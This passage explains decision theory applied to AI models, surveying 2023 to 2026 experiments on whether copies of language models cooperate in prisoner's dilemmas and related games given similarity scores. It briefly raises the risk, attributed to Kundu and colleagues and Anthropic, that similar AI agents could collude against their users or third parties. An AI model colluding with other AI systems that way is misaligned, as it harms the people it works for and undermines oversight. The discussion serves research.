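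Suppose that an agent of each species can either produce a benefit of 1 for its own kind or give 0.9 to the other, and that a human gives the other species' benefits 1.25 times the weight of her own species'. If she considers only her causal influence, she values the gift at 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, which is more than 1, so she gives. The other agent does the same, and each species gets 0.9 instead of 1, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma between altruists. Under EDT, a human who expects the other agent to choose as she does values both giving at 0.9 + 1.125 = 2.025 and both keeping at 1 + 1.25 = 2.25. She therefore keeps the benefit, and so does the other agent.

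## Experiments with AI models that face similar agents, 2023 to 2026

Two copies of an AI model have much better evidence of how closely their decisions will match than the human and the alien in the last example, and they are far more likely to meet. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a set of numbers called weights, and a company can run the same model on thousands of computers at once. If a buyer and a seller each send an AI agent to negotiate, both agents may be running the same model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that users tend to pick from the few most capable models. Models from different companies also behave alike in many ways, and may have learned from overlapping data.

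Cooperation between such agents won't always benefit other people. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against their users or third parties. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*) that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with each other without interacting directly. This could amplify some risks, but could also make beneficial cooperation easier.

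### Identical weights, different answers

Two copies of an LLM can answer the same question differently. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software that runs it usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. If the copies cooperate or defect at random, neither copy's choice is good evidence about the other's, as Lewis noted about replicas in general.

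A copy can still learn about the other copy from its own choice if it doesn't know how often its model cooperates. Suppose it thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The other copy then has an 82% chance of cooperating if it cooperates and an 18% chance if it defects, so the evidential gap is 0.64. If it knows the exact rate, the gap is zero, just as one flip of a coin with a known bias gives no evidence about the next. A model that has read accurate statistics about its own behaviour may therefore have less reason to cooperate with its copies under EDT.

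### Similarity scores from 0 to 100%

In 2023, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied simpler machine-learning agents that receive a number measuring how much they differ. Each player submits a policy, such as a program, that chooses a move based on that number. Submitting a less cooperative policy may change the number and cause the other player's policy to defect. Even a CDT agent can therefore have a reason to submit a cooperative policy.

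Kundu and colleagues removed this causal reason by giving LLMs a fixed similarity score. Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a player who cooperated gave up 1 point and the other player gained 2. They instructed each model to maximize its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. They defined similarity as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. They also told the model that the other agent saw the same score and was trying to maximize its own points. Models had interpreted the score in several incompatible ways when an earlier prompt said only that they were X% similar to their opponent.

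They tested nine models at eleven scores, with ten samples per decision. They also ran the game without mentioning similarity, and in that version every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. With a score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

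| Model | What happened as the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to zero |
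| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random, and cooperated slightly more often at higher scores |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. Ten samples are too few to measure any single rate precisely. For example, a model that cooperated a fifth of the time would have about an 11% chance of defecting in all ten. The overall pattern is more reliable because it holds across neighbouring scores.

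Cooperation varies widely among LLMs, so the defection without a score doesn't mean that they are generally uncooperative. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, most of them repeated, and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Repetition gives players causal reasons to cooperate, but some Claude models still cooperated more than half the time in the last of ten rounds, when nobody could retaliate. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability. An agent that knows who made its partner may therefore learn less about the partner's choice from its own.

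### What the models took a score to mean

An agent can turn "80% similar" into probabilities in at least two ways. It might suppose that the other agent copies its choice 80% of the time and otherwise decides independently, which makes the evidential gap 0.8. Or it might suppose that the other agent makes the same choice 80% of the time and the opposite choice 20% of the time, which makes the gap 0.6. In one sample of the models' written reasoning, Gemini used the first interpretation and worked out that it should cooperate when similarity was above 50%. In another, Claude Haiku used the second and calculated that at 80% similarity, cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4.

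A change in the payoffs helps to show which interpretation guided the models. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperating from 2 points to 5 and then to 10, and kept the cost at 1. Cooperation is worthwhile when the benefit multiplied by the gap exceeds the cost, so the score must exceed:

| Benefit to the other player | If the other agent otherwise decides independently | If it otherwise does the opposite |
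|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |

With the larger benefits, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10% to 30%, which fits only the first interpretation. This behavior is better evidence than the models' explanations, since an LLM's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made little difference, as one would expect if the models were comparing expected payoffs.

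The models mostly cooperated for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues had another LLM check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing their own payoff was an important justification for every model, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of the samples.

The models that defected at high scores often accepted that the other agent would make the same choice. At a score of 100%, Claude Haiku argued that both players reason identically and that defection dominates for both, so both will defect. GPT 5.4 mini argued the same way. This is the gap in Hofstadter's argument again, since a player who has already decided that dominance settles the question won't compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

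Copies can also disagree when the options are nearly tied. In two quoted samples at a score of 50%, Kimi K2.6 calculated that cooperating and defecting had the same expected value. It cooperated in one because the score made mutual cooperation possible, and defected in the other because defection had the better worst case. Gemini switched more sharply when it reasoned for longer, and at the highest reasoning setting it switched at about 50%, as expected under the first interpretation.

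### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues generalized this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. They suppose that if one player changes her strategy, each other player makes the same change with some probability b and otherwise stays put. In a two-player game where the players' positions are interchangeable, a shared strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

u(s, s) ≥ (1 − b) × u(s′, s) + b × u(s′, s′),

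where u(s′, s) is the payoff to a player who uses s′ against s. With b = 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. With b = 1, it says that nobody would gain if everyone changed together, as in Roemer's simple Kantian equilibrium.

In the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose both players are defecting and get 1 each. A player who switched to cooperating would expect 2b, so she would switch if b is greater than 1/2. If both are cooperating, they get 2 each, and a player who switched to defecting would expect 1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b. She would switch only if b is less than 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when b is greater than 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is less than 1/2.

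The switch can be more gradual in other games. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players defect when b is at most 1/4, cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b) when b is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate when b is higher. Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of b. The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one takes customers from the other, has none when b is between 0.4 and 0.5.

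When agents are very similar, a similarity equilibrium gives each player nearly what she would get if everyone used the best shared strategy. Her payoff falls short of that by at most R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹), where n is the number of players and R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. The guarantee weakens as the group grows. With b = 0.9, the bound is 10% of R for two players but 61% for ten.

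Kundu and colleagues present the equilibrium as a description of how LLMs behave. They don't claim to have shown that ideal agents would follow it, and a causal decision theorist would reject it.

### Other games and other wordings

In their remaining experiments, Kundu and colleagues used five of the nine models. A three-player public goods game was harder for these models than the prisoner's dilemma. Each player could contribute a point, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the three. Claude Haiku never contributed, and DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time, but Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60% or higher.

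A player who contributes loses half a point after she gets her share back, and each additional contributor gives her half a point. She should therefore contribute if she expects more than one extra contributor among the two others, which again requires a score above 50%. A model that applied the same reasoning to both games would have switched at the same score in each. The models may have been put off by the small chance that both other players would join them, which is only 25% at a score of 50%, though a player doesn't need both to join.

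In a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium, the models cooperated readily without a similarity score and became more cautious when the score was low. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Most models swerved about 90% of the time without a score, and nearly always with one. But at a score of zero, Gemma always drove straight. Its reasoning was that a completely different agent would swerve, which treats zero similarity as negative correlation. The score could equally mean that the two decisions were unrelated.

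Some models also chose differently when Kundu and colleagues stated the same scores as differences, so that 80% similar became 20% different. Claude Haiku defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, while Gemini changed little. The two descriptions contain the same information, so any theory that depends only on probabilities and payoffs must recommend the same choice under both.

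### Scores that mean nothing

Under EDT, a similarity score gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence of what the other agent will do in this game. Kundu and colleagues tested whether the models noticed this by telling them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included expert-level science questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test, a survey of everyday interests and the same prisoner's dilemma with similarity scores. In two further versions, the stated source was die rolls or coin tosses unrelated to either agent.

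The source of the score made little difference, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider its relevance. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded even to the random scores. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized them as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%. In the original experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. These results count against a purely evidential explanation of the models' cooperation. Some models apparently responded to the word "similar" in much the same way that people are more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

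Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores by comparing the models' answers on four sets of questions. Apart from the science questions, on which the models often disagreed, the scores ranged from 62% to 99%. They also showed each model another's answers and reasoning, and asked it to judge how similar they were. The models usually gave high ratings, even on the science questions. When the models then played the prisoner's dilemma, their average payoffs were:

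| Source of the score | Score from agreement between answers | Score from the models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert science questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, so the best of these scores is about 73% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Similarity is therefore roughly as effective as some other methods of getting LLMs to cooperate, such as repeated play and having a third party play on the agents' behalf.

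A high average payoff doesn't show that the scores were good evidence. Two models can agree on 90% of moral questions because most of the questions have an obvious answer. Their agreement is then weak evidence of whether one would change its choice in a prisoner's dilemma if the other did. GPT 5.4 mini is the clearest case, because it defects at every score. An agent that knows this has an evidential gap of zero when it plays GPT 5.4 mini, however closely their answers match elsewhere, and it would get nothing by cooperating.

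In 2026, Za, Panos and Cuheln used a more direct method, telling the models whether their partner would reach the same conclusion. According to Kundu and colleagues, cooperation depended on whether the models expected to share their partner's reasoning, not on whether the two were the same model. This is sensible, since two copies of a model may receive different instructions, and different models may reason alike about a simple game.

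### Agents that predict themselves

An AI system could also come to reason evidentially without anyone giving it a score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of learning agent. A decoupled agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, but treats its own policy as separate from the world. An embedded agent also predicts its own actions, since each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes them.

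Suppose an embedded agent gives an 80% probability to universes in which it and another player run the same program, and 20% to universes in which their programs are unrelated. It doesn't yet know whether any of the programs cooperates, and thinks cooperation and defection equally likely for each. Its joint predictions are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 45% | 5% |
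| Agent defects | 5% | 45% |

If the agent supposes that it cooperates, the other player has a 90% chance of cooperating (45 out of 50), compared with 10% if it supposes that it defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. A decoupled agent that gave the other player a 50% chance of cooperating whatever it did would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

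The agent reasons evidentially because it chooses between acts by predicting what else is likely to be true if it performs each one. It could make the same predictions but ignore the link between its act and the other player's when choosing, as a CDT agent would. Meulemans and colleagues argue that using the link is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. A causal decision theorist can accept everything in the table but still reject that conclusion.

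Meulemans and colleagues expect correlated decisions because agents may have a common origin, as AI systems built from the same model do, or may arrive separately at similar solutions to the same problem. They also prove that an ideal agent would expect some similarity before it had any evidence. Such an agent gives higher probabilities to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar programs has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

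The mechanism depends on the agent's uncertainty about itself. Once it knows both programs, its choice gives it no further evidence about the other player. This is the tickle defence, with knowledge of a program in place of knowledge of a craving. The main theoretical result also assumes that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. Under that assumption, embedded agents learn to predict what happens and come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs could still be wrong about choices the agents never make. For example, two agents that always defect may never find out that if one had cooperated, the other would have too.

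In August 2026, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues reported experiments with foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most AI agents run, in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. When the agents planned by predicting the results of their options, they consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues explain that the agents inferred how similar they were either from a history of playing each other or from how each had played the same scripted opponents.

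The version with scripted opponents is the better test of evidential reasoning, because agents that have played each other may cooperate as a result of having influenced each other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues studied this causal kind of cooperation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), where agents take account of how their behaviour shapes what others learn. Two agents that have only played scripted opponents have not influenced each other, so each can learn how similar the other is without having trained it to cooperate.

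### Which theory do the models prefer?

Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and three colleagues wrote a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test whether a model can work out what CDT and EDT recommend, and others ask which choice or theory it favours. The team found that models that did better on the first kind tended to favour EDT more. Anthropic reported the same trend in the Opus 4.7 system card.

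The trend may not be about EDT in particular. One of the people behind the questions commented on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that EDT and FDT almost always give the same answer to them, so the results fit growing support for either theory. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT. Yudkowsky suggested that the pattern of a model's answers might show support for FDT. Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them, so most of its departures from EDT were also departures from FDT. In one, a disguised smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks both theories recommend smoking once EDT includes the tickle defence.

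The trend would be some evidence for EDT or FDT if more capable models favoured those theories because they understood the arguments better. But most human decision theorists disagree and take both boxes. The models also learned from human writing, including forums where many people defend FDT, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who had thought about the problem independently.

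Copies that cooperate get higher payoffs, but this doesn't show that an agent should count the correlation between their choices as a reason to cooperate, just as one-boxers' winnings don't show that one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem. Experiments can measure how strongly two models' choices are correlated, which an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) needs to know, but they can't show that the agent should follow EDT in the first place.

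Training can also change which theory a model favours. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes the effect of training Kimi K2.6 on twin prisoner's dilemmas with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. When it didn't choose CDT, it mostly favoured FDT or updateless decision theory. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose FDT in all 100 samples.

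Ordinary reinforcement learning may well favour defection even between copies if it rewards each copy for its own points. The copies' outputs are sampled separately, so they sometimes make different choices, and whatever one copy does, the other scores more by defecting. Kimi's shift toward causal decision theory (CDT) may therefore reflect what its training rewarded rather than a better argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
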